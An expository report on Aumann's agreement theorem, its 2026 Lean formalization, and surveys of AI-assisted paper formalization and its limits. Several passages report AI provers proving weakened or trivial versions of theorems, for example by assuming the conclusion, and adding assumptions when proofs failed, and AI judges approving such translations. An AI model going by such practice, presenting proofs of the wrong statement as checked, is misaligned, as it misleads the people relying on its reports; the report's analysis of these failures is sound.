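| Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows that Ben knows E | 1–6 |
| Any longer statement of this kind | 1–6 |

### The proof

Ann and Ben start with the same probabilities, called their common *prior*, p. After learning their cells, each has a *posterior* probability for an event A. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is q₁ and Ben's is q₂.

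1. Let P be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. By the definition of common knowledge, Ann's posterior is q₁ and Ben's is q₂ in every state in P.
2. P consists of whole cells of Ann's that do not overlap. Her posterior in a cell C is p(A and C)/p(C), so p(A and C) = q₁p(C) for each of them.
3. Adding up over these cells gives p(A and P) = q₁p(P).
4. P also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so p(A and P) = q₂p(P). Since p(P) is not zero, q₁ = q₂.

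For example, suppose the twelve-sided die shows at most 6, and Ann's posterior for some event is ½ for each of the first three pairs. The event then contains three of the numbers from 1 to 6. If Ben's posterior were ⅔ for each of the first two triples, the event would contain four of them, which is impossible. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* explains the idea without sums: if you know that your probability will be q₁ whatever else you learn, it must already be q₁.

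Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Let the six-sided die show 1, and let A be the event that the roll is odd. Ann's posterior is ½ and Ben's is ⅔. Ben knows Ann's posterior because it is ½ for every pair, and Ann knows Ben's because both numbers in her pair belong to his first triple. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, because he thinks the roll may be 3. If it were, Ann would consider 4 possible and would not know whether his posterior was ⅔ or ⅓. Aumann gives a four-state example with the same structure.

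If Ann and Ben keep announcing their posteriors, they end up agreeing. Ann says ½, from which Ben learns nothing. Ben says ⅔, from which Ann learns that the roll is at most 3. If it were 3, she would now be certain that it was odd, so when she says ½ again, Ben rules out 3 and his posterior also becomes ½. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

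### The step that Aumann asserted

Aumann defines common knowledge by the meet but explains it by the endless chain, so he has to show that the two are equivalent. He calls a state *reachable* if a sequence of overlapping cells, alternately Ann's and Ben's, leads to it from the true state. He argues that every statement in the chain is true exactly when the event includes all the reachable states. He then states, without proof, that the reachable states form a cell of the meet.

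This is true, and it takes three short arguments to prove:

1. *The reachable states consist of whole cells.* If a state is reachable, so is everything else in Ann's cell around it, because the sequence either ends with that cell already or can continue with it. The same goes for Ben's cells.
2. *Reachability sorts the states into a partition.* Anyone can follow a sequence backwards, or join two sequences that meet at a state, so two groups of mutually reachable states are either identical or have nothing in common. By the first argument, this partition never splits a cell of Ann's or Ben's.
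3. *No finer partition will do.* In any common coarsening, a cell that contains part of one of Ann's or Ben's cells contains all of it. A sequence of overlapping cells that starts inside can therefore never leave, so the cell includes every reachable state.

The economist Edward Green had already written out this argument in *Events Concerning Knowledge* (2012), where he describes Aumann as having sketched the equivalence and proves the missing part as a lemma about relations. The printed proof makes a small indexing error when it joins two sequences. After following the first for m steps, it continues from the mth term of the second instead of from its beginning. A reader can easily correct this, but a proof assistant would reject the line.

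For Ann to know that Ben knows E, Aumann requires E to include *all* of Ben's cells that overlap Ann's. This is correct, because Ben has to know E in every state that Ann considers possible. Suppose the six-sided die shows 3. Ben knows that the roll is at most 3, but Ann can't be sure that he does, because for all she knows the roll is 4. According to an objection that has circulated online since 2010, Aumann's mathematics doesn't match the English, which should require E to include only *some* overlapping cell. The objection is wrong about this, but it is right that "common knowledge" demands far more than people usually mean when they say that they know each other's opinions, as Aumann also says.

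The four-step proof of the agreement theorem does not use the asserted step. It requires only that P be made up of whole cells of Ann's partition and also of whole cells of Ben's, which follows from the definition of the meet. The step is needed to show that the theorem is about who knows what. The GameTheory library from the last section avoids the meet by using events that are self-evident to both people, meaning that both know of such an event whenever it happens. These are exactly the events made up of whole cells of both partitions, so the same proof applies.

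Lean therefore exposes the gap only if the user formalizes both definitions of common knowledge, the meet and the endless chain, and tries to prove them equivalent. If the user defines common knowledge only by the meet, as Aumann did, Lean accepts the theorem without a proof of that equivalence.

### The Lean paper and the "broken proof"

Ruize Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Duke Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang formalized the theorem in *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally* (2026). Kominers is an economist at Harvard, and Ono is a mathematician at Axiom Math, a start-up whose AI system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean. The paper's repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains AxiomProver's inputs and outputs for the agreement theorem and a version for approximate belief. People cleaned up the formalization of the agreement theorem, while that of the approximate version is AxiomProver's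 own output. According to Reservoir's *AgreeToDisagree* (2026), the files came out on 27 May.

*Fortune* covered the work five days later. The first version of the article, *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), said that Axiom's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. It added that theorems in information economics and platform design, and even the merger guidelines used in antitrust cases, rested on this unexamined foundation. The revised version, *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, has a softer headline and says only that Aumann never proved "all of the underlying structures". Both versions claim that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem until Axiom did.

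That claim is false. Aumann's paragraph is a complete proof of the formal result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* writes out essentially the same proof for finitely many states.

Neither version of the article identifies the assumption that AxiomProver flagged. The best match in the 1976 paper is the claim that the reachable states form a cell of the meet. If AxiomProver flagged that claim, this report classifies it as a gap, because the claim is true but the paper does not justify it. The gap is small, comparable to the one in the first short proof of Arrow's theorem, and no result that relies on the agreement theorem has to change.

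Economists' reactions fit this grade. Kominers told Lichtenberg that colleagues responded, "Oh, well, that makes sense. Aumann knows this." Kominers himself claimed only that the proof relied on more structure than people had noticed or taught, which is more modest than what the headlines claimed. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, quoted a saying among Lean users that a proof is wrong if nobody can formalize it. Aumann's proof passes that test, because the project formalized it. Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in antitrust work and has no connection with Axiom, said the big disputes over the merger guidelines are about questions such as how to define a market, not about proving results in a model.

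Kominers and the Axiom group also announced the formalization at a Paris workshop for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary. Aaronson mentioned the formalization in the blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, and a reader replied that the Lean proof was good for bringing out implicit assumptions. Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from it that wasn't already well known, since people had understood for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior.

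The reader answered that the theorem requires less than a common prior. Ann's and Ben's priors only have to give A the same probability *conditional on P*, the relevant cell of the meet. For example, Ann may think the twelve-sided die is loaded towards high numbers while Ben thinks it is fair. If both consider the numbers from 1 to 6 equally likely, the theorem still applies whenever the roll is at most 6.

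This is correct, but the weaker assumption is less useful than it seems. If Ann and Ben have separate priors, steps 1 to 3 of the proof show that each person's commonly known posterior equals their own prior probability of A conditional on P. Assuming that these two conditional probabilities are equal therefore amounts to assuming the conclusion. A common prior is stronger than necessary, but people can assess it before they know the posteriors.

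### Assumptions inside the word "partition"

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman had already identified by hand four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but that the one-sentence version of the theorem does not mention. Three of them are about what Ann and Ben commonly know: which prior they share, that each of them updates it by conditionalization (the ordinary rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

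The theorem can fail without the third, even though it sounds harmless. Suppose a dial shows 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Ann sees it from a distance. If it shows 1 or 2, she can rule out only 3, and if it shows 3, she can rule out only 1. Ben sees nothing.

| Dial shows | Numbers Ann considers possible | Ann's probability of 2 | Ben's probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | ½ | ⅓ |
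| 2 | 1, 2 | ½ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 2, 3 | ½ | ⅓ |

Each person's probability is the same whatever the dial shows, so both probabilities are common knowledge, yet they differ from each other. The proof fails at step 2 because Ann's two sets overlap, so adding them up counts the number 2 twice. When the dial shows 3, Ann knows that it shows 2 or 3, but she doesn't know that she knows this. If she did, she could conclude that the dial shows 3, because that is the only case in which she can rule out 1.

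Aumann's formal result excludes this case because it explicitly assumes that each person's information is a partition. The popular version, about people with common priors, leaves this assumption unstated. A reader who compared that version with a Lean theorem would find the partitions in the formal definitions, but would still have to work out what they imply about Ann's self-knowledge.

Aumann did discuss some of the conditions in the 1976 paper. He pointed out that the partitions themselves must be common knowledge, and argued that requiring this loses no generality because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. He also treated the common prior as open to dispute. He presented the fact that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities as possible evidence against common priors, though such people may instead suspect each other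 of systematic errors.

Extending the theorem beyond partitions has led to mistakes too. Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, corrects an agreement theorem that Geanakoplos claimed in 1989. As with IRC in matching theory, a human reader found the error.

### When knowledge has no probability

Aumann also assumes that whenever a cell of Ann's overlaps a cell of Ben's, the overlap has positive probability. The proof needs only the slightly weaker assumption that each person's own cells have positive probability, because those are the only probabilities it divides by. Under either assumption, a partition can have only countably many cells, because at most n disjoint events can each have a probability of 1/n or more.

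This excludes information such as an exact temperature or share price. *Events Concerning Knowledge* (Green 2010), an earlier draft of the 2012 paper, shows that the theorem cannot simply drop the restriction. Suppose a spinner stops at a random point between 0 and 1. By the axiom of choice, the lower half of this range contains a non-measurable set V, one so irregular that it has no probability. Ann learns the exact point, except that she cannot tell a point x in V from x + ½, so each of her cells contains at most two points.

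The spinner stops in the lower half with probability ½. Ann knows that this has happened if the point is in the lower half but not in V. Since V has no defined probability, neither does the event that she knows. The 2012 paper turns this into a decision problem. A manufacturer will lose a lawsuit only if a scientist *knows* that its product is harmful. If the event that the scientist knows this has no defined probability, the manufacturer cannot calculate the expected profit from selling the product.

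The same problem arises with common knowledge. Suppose Ben learns the exact point if it is in the lower half, and otherwise learns only that it is in the upper half. His upper-half cell overlaps Ann's cell for every x in V, so one cell of the meet consists of the upper half together with V. That cell has no probability either, so p(P) in the proof is undefined.

Green's repair requires each person's information to come from a measurable signal, such as an instrument reading. Every cell of the meet then has a probability, but with continuous signals it is typically zero, so the division in the proof is still invalid. The natural generalization is that Ann and Ben have zero probability of commonly knowing that their posteriors differ. In 2010, Green could prove this in general only by adding an axiom to ordinary set theory, and conjectured that under a rival axiom, common knowledge of an ordinary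 event could have no defined probability. The 2012 version proves from the usual axioms that this can't happen, and extends the agreement theorem to a broad class of continuous settings.

Aumann's theorem is unaffected because the 1976 paper states the restriction, but later work ignores it. The theorem implies that traders with a common prior cannot commonly know that they would all gain from a purely speculative trade. Green notes that finance researchers routinely apply this result, the no-trade theorem, to continuous signals, although the standard versions cover only countably many possible signals. For example, in a 1996 paper by Michael Brennan and Henry Cao, each investor receives a normally distributed signal. In such papers, countability is a hidden assumption unless someone proves a version of the no-trade theorem that covers their models.

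### Approximate common knowledge

Real people rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense, since any doubt about whether a message arrived prevents it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore introduced *common p-belief* in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. AxiomProver's second theorem is a version of the agreement theorem for common p-belief.

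An approximate result follows from nearly the same proof as the exact one. Let E be the event that the posteriors q₁ and q₂ are common p-belief. Whenever E happens, Ann gives E a probability of at least p. Let D be the union of the cells in which she does so. Her posterior is q₁ throughout D, so the probability of A given D is q₁. E lies inside D and has at least p times its probability, so the probability of A given E is within 1 − p of q₁. By the same argument for Ben, it is also within 1 − p of q₂. The two posteriors can therefore differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is 0.95.

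Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, take another approach, which also covers continuous information. They say that an event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold:

- For each person, some event that they can recognize differs from B by at most a fraction δ of B's probability.
- At most a fraction ε of B's probability lies outside A.

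If δ and ε are both zero, this is ordinary common knowledge. Otherwise, Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that the two posteriors can differ by at most an amount that depends on δ and ε.

They also prove the equivalence that Aumann sketched, in this more general form. In the exact case, the chain "Ann knows, Ben knows that Ann knows, ..." corresponds to a shrinking sequence of events. Ann can recognize the odd-numbered events and Ben the even-numbered ones, and both halves of the sequence shrink to the same event B. Anyone who can recognize every event in a sequence can also recognize their intersection, so both can recognize B, as the direct definition requires. For the approximate case, they show that the limit of nearly recognizable events is also nearly recognizable. Non-measurable events like Green's cannot arise, because the definition refers only to events that have a probability.

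## Checking whole papers with AI: how many needed repair, and what the check misses

Most of the cases so far concern famous theorems or faults that somebody happened to notice, so they cannot show how often published results need repair. Measuring that requires choosing a set of papers and reporting on all of them. This was impractical until 2026, when language models became good enough to write most of the Lean code. Several groups have since checked whole papers, often finding small faults but rarely one that overturned a main result. But a model can mistranslate a theorem into Lean and then prove the wrong statement.

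### Garg's papers in economics and computation

By July 2026, Garg had fully formalized 20 papers in the EconCSLib project and partly formalized another four. Garg co-wrote 14 of the 20. The other six are prominent papers in the field, such as Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching and a 2007 paper on the auctions that sell search advertising. By November, the project had a new name and contained 38 fully formalized papers and three partly formalized ones, according to Applied Modeling Lib's *A Lean library and workflow for formalizing applied mathematical research papers*.

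Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the Lean code, sometimes working overnight without help. OpenAI provided the subscription for free, but at list prices the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,400, or roughly $900 to $1,300 each.

Garg found no fatal mistake in any paper. There were several minor bugs that could be patched, some unspoken assumptions, and some true theorems with incorrect proofs, for which the agent found new ones. Garg gives no total, but describes these faults:

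| Subject of the paper | Fault | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rating systems (2025) | A quantity "strictly" decreases only if the chance of a good review is neither 0 nor 1 | Hidden assumption |
| Recommendations (2024) | A printed bound appears to lack a factor of 2 | False statement, with no effect on the result it supports |
| Demographic prediction (2025) | The proof leaves a step about continuous distributions underspecified | Gap |
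| Auctions of digital goods (2001) | A limit on revenue covers all truthful auctions, where the 2006 journal version covers only "monotone" ones | Probably a hidden assumption, which the journal version states |
| Fair division (2004, partly formalized) | A proof picks the smallest endpoint where it needs the largest | Gap, probably a misprint |
| Local voting (2019, partly formalized) | Lean proves one theorem as stated only under an extra condition on the space of options | Probably a hidden assumption |

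The rating paper studies sites that combine a product's reviews with a starting score. Suppose each of n reviews is good with probability q, and the starting score counts as much as m reviews. The variance of the rating, which measures how much luck affects it, is then nq(1 − q)/(n + m)². With ten reviews and q = ½, raising m from 0 to 10 cuts the variance from 0.025 to 0.00625. But if q = 1, every review is good and the variance is zero for every m, so it cannot strictly decrease as m rises.

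The fair-division proof cuts a line, such as a long cake, into pieces that every player values at no more than some limit. Each piece should be as long as the limit allows, but the printed instruction, taken literally, makes each piece as short as possible, so the cutting never reaches the end of the cake.

Four of these six faults are in fully formalized papers, so at least four of the 20 needed some repair. Four papers were only partly formalized, mainly because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary results about computational complexity, random processes and optimization.

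Some apparent faults in the papers were the agent's mistakes. When checking a paper on surge pricing, it wrote long proofs to avoid a possible division by zero because it had missed that the paper's assumptions already ruled this out.

### PaperFormalizer and the effect of counting results

The developers of *PaperFormalizer* tested it on three of their own papers. One AI agent splits a paper into separate statements, and another reviews each one in ordinary mathematical language. After this review, other agents translate the statements into Lean and prove them. If a repair would substantially change a main result, the paper's authors decide how to make it.

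| Subject of the paper | Results | Needed revision | Refuted, with no repair that keeps the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 | 2 |
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Twenty of the 48 results needed revision, a far higher share than the faults Garg describes would suggest. Two results were refuted, but neither is a main result of its paper.

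One reason for the difference is that these figures count results, and a single error can make several results false. In the paper on extreme events, the five false results come from two independent errors, though some of the later proofs also had errors of their own. The more important error is in a formula for the effect of a treatment when some unobserved influence is extreme. The proof assumes that, among people with the same level of that influence, the treated show what would have happened to the untreated under treatment. The stated conditions do not guarantee this.

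The AI reviewer's counterexample can be illustrated with storms. Suppose a coin toss decides which towns get a sea wall, and a storm exceeds strength w with probability 1/w³. In towns with a wall, its benefit equals the storm's strength. In the others, a wall's benefits would have had the same overall distribution but in reverse order, with the smallest benefits in the strongest storms. The coin toss is independent of the benefits, as the paper requires. Among storms stronger than some large t, the average benefit, measured in units of t, is 3/2 in towns with a wall and almost 0 in the others. The true average is therefore 3/4, but the formula gives 3/2 because it uses only the towns with a wall.

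The repair requires treatment to be unrelated to the average potential outcomes even when the unobserved influence is known, and adds technical conditions. The original counts as false because the counterexample lies within the paper's own setting. According to another false lemma, an estimate's error shrinks like n^(−1/5) as the number of observations n grows, but for some kinds of noise it shrinks only like n^(−2/15).

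The reviewer found these errors by reading, before any agent wrote Lean code, so AI can find some faults without formalization and at much lower cost. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to read a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. Some of its findings were counterexamples to published theorems. Another was an error that a co-author had already noticed in a proof from Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof.

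### Comparisons from mathematics and physics

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues at Imperial College London formalized the main theorem statements, without proofs, of 50 papers from the *Annals*, a top journal in pure mathematics. They report that an AI audit found seven papers with missing conditions that made the theorem false as stated. Most of these conditions are trivial. In one paper, a positive number must be at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. Another theorem fails for polynomials with no variables, an edge case like the auction with one bidder.

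All seven faults are hidden assumptions, a rate of 14%. The true share of papers with faults could be higher, because checking a statement does not reveal errors in its proof. The group had also found a few missing conditions by hand before the audit.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger test. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from Axiom, which also formalized Aumann's theorem, announced a complete Lean proof that AI agents, running dozens at a time, wrote over 24 days. The theorem held, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, about one per 440 pages. It also found many smaller faults, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and dropped hypotheses.

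Mathematicians had found larger gaps in the classification by hand. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose separate project *FormaTheoria* formalizes parts of the same proof, recount that one class of groups remained a gap for more than two decades after mathematicians announced the theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed two volumes to fill it. Later, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled in another missing case.

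In 2026 the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith formalized a widely cited 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, an extension of the standard theory of particle physics. He found an error in the argument that invalidated the paper's main theorem on when the model is stable.

### Why these counts are hard to compare

None of these samples is random, and they are biased in different directions. Famous papers probably have fewer remaining faults than ordinary ones, because many people have read them and taught from them. The six classics in Garg's sample are therefore weak evidence of how many faults a typical journal article has.

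Authors who check their own papers know what each statement was supposed to mean, so they can treat an omission as something any reader would have understood. For the paper on extreme events, *PaperFormalizer* lists 94 clarifications of this kind in addition to the repairs. An outsider might have counted some of them as hidden assumptions.

Problems also get more attention than successful checks. *PaperFormalizer* uses the paper with five false results as its case study and gives only one sentence to the paper that passed in full. Its developers and Axiom also have an interest in showing that their tools find errors. *PaperFormalizer* does report all three outcomes, so readers can see how many papers were checked.

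Other faults never become public. Castillo-Ramirez notes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts know of many mistakes only by word of mouth. Garg asks whether an error needs an erratum if one extra assumption fixes it, and what to do about faults in other people's papers. Requiring an erratum for every small repair might produce more than the field could handle.

The software can also hide a fault by repairing it. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and every project passed Lean's check with no missing proofs. But when the system repeatedly fails to prove a theorem, it may add an assumption, which reviewers accept if the rest of the paper supports it. The 20 successes therefore do not show that all 20 papers were correct as printed.

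Browning and colleagues' 14% is probably the least biased of these figures, because they did not write the papers and had no reason to expect faults in them. But they began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean and covered only a quarter of the papers published in the period.

### When Lean proves the wrong theorem

All the counts of proved results assume that the Lean statements match the papers. Igor Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, tested this assumption for Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle produced a complete, Lean-checked proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were faithful to the book. So for about 250 problems, it proved something other than what the book asked.

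One of the problems is to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed in either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. To weigh 5, for example, put the 9 in one pan and the object, the 3 and the 1 in the other. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but left out the claim that there is only one.

Rivin does not explain who judged faithfulness or how, and the write-up promotes Rivin's own system, for which it reports a score of 97.4%. The test also dates from March 2026, and Bai and colleagues' later result is better documented. Two experts compared each paper with its Lean version and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. Even so, seven of the 20 papers contained at least one of the 21 unfaithful items.

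If a translation error makes the statement false, the proof fails and somebody investigates, but an error that makes the statement weaker or trivial also makes it easier to prove, so attempting the proof doesn't catch it. The errors that remain after a successful proof therefore tend to make it look as if Lean has established more than it has.

The simplest way to weaken a theorem is to assume what it should prove. According to one remark in Bai and colleagues' sample, the path followed by a certain system converges in a strong sense if a function has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean version assumed that the function has this property and concluded the same thing. Its proof was one word, `id`, Lean's function that returns its input unchanged. Bai and colleagues' AI checker had approved the translation. Garg's agent made subtler errors of this kind when it assumed an intermediate step of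 a proof and derived only the rest.

Changing the order of "for every" and "there is" can also weaken a theorem, just as "everyone has a mother" is a weaker claim than "someone is everyone's mother". Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found this in a Lean project on sets of numbers without evenly spaced triples. The theorem in the project's paper is stated with one constant that works for every set, but the Lean version lets the constant depend on the set.

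A wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that missed an extra condition in the last line of a long textbook definition. Early checks did not catch the omission, and later agents worked around the faulty definition without correcting it. Such an error can spread until a person has to undo the whole chain of results that depend on it.

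Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of formal problem statements, translators can forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 statements in this collection in October 2026, and 511 corrections of translation errors.

### Reading "checked in Lean"

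In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to test such claims. He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so this error would be found.

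Sometimes the Lean code does not include the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the file covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

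Comparing statements takes far longer when the definitions are new. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, that group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof is not evidence against a definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

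Buzzard next checks whether the code compiles, which means running Lean on all of it. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the work until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code that compiles may still rest on something unproved. The placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a theorem can depend on it indirectly, through an earlier lemma. An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on "sorry". Most ordinary mathematics uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so any other name on the list needs an explanation. This check requires no judgement about meaning.

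Axiom-audited formalizations go further by repeating the test automatically. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* concerns games in which players do best by cooperating but take a risk if they cooperate alone. Each of its 56 declarations has a recorded list of permitted axioms, and the code won't compile if a list changes. The main theorem relies on a trusted outside source to report the players' intentions truthfully, so the project includes one source that meets the definition of truthfulness and one that doesn't. Paulson recommended this remedy for vacuous definitions.

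A list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't show what the theorem assumes in its statement, so someone still has to read the hypotheses. For example, a theorem that reads "if the Kadec–Klee property holds, then it holds" needs no unusual axioms to prove.

### Expert-written definitions and AI judges

The two EconCSLib projects divide this reading differently. Bei and colleagues have an expert specify each shared definition and check that it captures the economic idea, while AI fills in the proofs. They found AI very good at routine proofs, but it sometimes wrote statements that didn't describe the intended object or weren't useful for later theorems. This supervision takes time, and their library had about 40,000 lines when Garg's had nearly a million.

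Garg relies mostly on AI judges to check that the Lean statements match the papers. One model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper. Another compares that version with the original, and may mark a match as uncertain. But the judges run on the same system that wrote the Lean code, so they may repeat its mistakes. As of July 2026, people had reviewed only 10 of the 704 listed statements in the 20 formalized papers. All ten were in the rating paper, and the reviewer marked two as uncertain because they used definitions from the shared library, such as that of convexity. Garg also admits being unable to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard way of choosing options by their chance of being best, is correct.

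Venturim and colleagues tested how well AI models judge whether the statements in a Lean project match those in the paper. They used 98 definitions and results from three papers with corresponding Lean projects, and had two annotators agree on the right answers. Ordinary software, rather than the models, checked for missing proofs.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Items classified correctly | 91.8% | 92.5% |
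| "Formalized" verdicts that were wrong | 17.9% | 0% |
| Truly formalized items that it recognized | 85.7% | 52.4% |

The overall scores are nearly the same, but the models made different errors. Gemini accepted some statements that did not match the paper, while GPT-6 Sol rejected faithful ones over immaterial differences. The stricter model, GPT-6 Sol, is safer for checking a paper, because a person reviewing the rejected statements can catch a wrong rejection but may never look at the accepted ones. Asking the same model again helps little, since each gave the same verdict in all three runs on at least 96 of the 98 items. The last two rows of the table are less certain because only seven items were truly formalized.

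Experts also make translation errors. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each in depth, but the AI audit found mistakes in 11 of them, in addition to the seven papers with missing conditions. The auditing models could test special cases and try to disprove a statement, not just compare two texts. People reviewed the findings and corrected the statements before release, and by October nobody had reported another translation error.

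Garg hopes to use Bei and colleagues' definitions in future. Readers would then need to check only the statements specific to each paper, without rechecking what "convex" or "stable" means in Lean.

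## The theorems that alignment arguments cite

Lean can check a proof, and a reader can confirm that the formal statement matches the paper, but neither check stops people from citing the theorem for more than it establishes. This matters for writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, because that field borrows most of its theorems from older ones:

- *Expected utility.* In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that AI systems will maximize expected utility unless they have weaknesses that make them waste resources.
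- *The complete class theorem and Cox's theorem*, about statistical decisions and degrees of belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, cites both in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* as more rigorous relatives of Omohundro's argument.
- *Harsanyi's theorem*, about acting for several people at once. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell start from it in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).
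- *Arrow's theorem.* Abhilash Mishra uses results of this kind in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) to argue that no single voting method can align AI systems with everyone.
- *The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.* Vincent Conitzer and colleagues discuss strategic voting in a 2024 paper on using people's feedback to train AI systems.
- *Aumann's agreement theorem.* Aran Nayebi (2025) models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems try to agree on objectives.
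- *Power-seeking theorems*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Richard Ngo and colleagues cite them in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).
- *Cooperation between programs that read each other's code.* Critch, Michael Dennis and Russell apply it to companies and other institutions in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

None of these theorems is about neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, so each argument must also show that its theorem applies to real machines.

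### Cox's theorem and Halpern's counterexample

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox set out to show that anyone who measures degrees of belief with numbers and follows two common-sense rules is in effect using probabilities. The first rule is that your belief that a claim is false depends only on your belief that it is true. The second is that your belief in "A and B" depends only on your belief in A and your belief in B given A. The belief in both is therefore a function F(x, y), where x is the belief in B given A and y is the belief in A. For probabilities, F is multiplication.

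The proof uses three claims, such as "it rains", "the match is off" and "Ann stays home". Let z be the belief in the first claim, y the belief in the second given the first, and x the belief in the third given the other two. There are two ways to work out the belief in all three, and they must agree, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox treated this equation as true for every x, y and z in a continuous range. With some smoothness assumptions, F then becomes multiplication once we suitably relabel the degrees of belief.

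The computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a counterexample in 1999. If there are finitely many possibilities, only finitely many combinations of x, y and z occur, and the equation can fail for the others. An example similar to Halpern's has 12 possibilities in four groups of three. In each group, A is the claim that one of the first two possibilities is true, and B is the claim that the first one is.

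| Group | Belief in B given A | Belief in A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 5/19 | slightly less than 3/19 |

Suppose we combine the degrees of belief 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The first two give 3/11 (group 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (group 3). If we start with the last two instead, we get 5/19 (group 2), and combining that with 3/5 gives slightly less than 3/19 (group 4). Cox's rules allow the two results to differ because no three claims in the example have these degrees of belief in succession. But no relabelling can turn the beliefs into probabilities, because the product of the three new labels would have to equal the labels of both 3/19 and the smaller number, and two different degrees of belief can't have the same label.

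Halpern traces the repair to a 1994 textbook by the logician Jeff Paris, who states a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be three successive claims whose degrees of belief come as close to those numbers as you like. The condition requires infinitely many possibilities. In a follow-up paper, Halpern gave several other sets of assumptions that would also work, and judged all of them rather strong. A common defence is that any finite problem can include extra claims about, say, an endless series of coin tosses.

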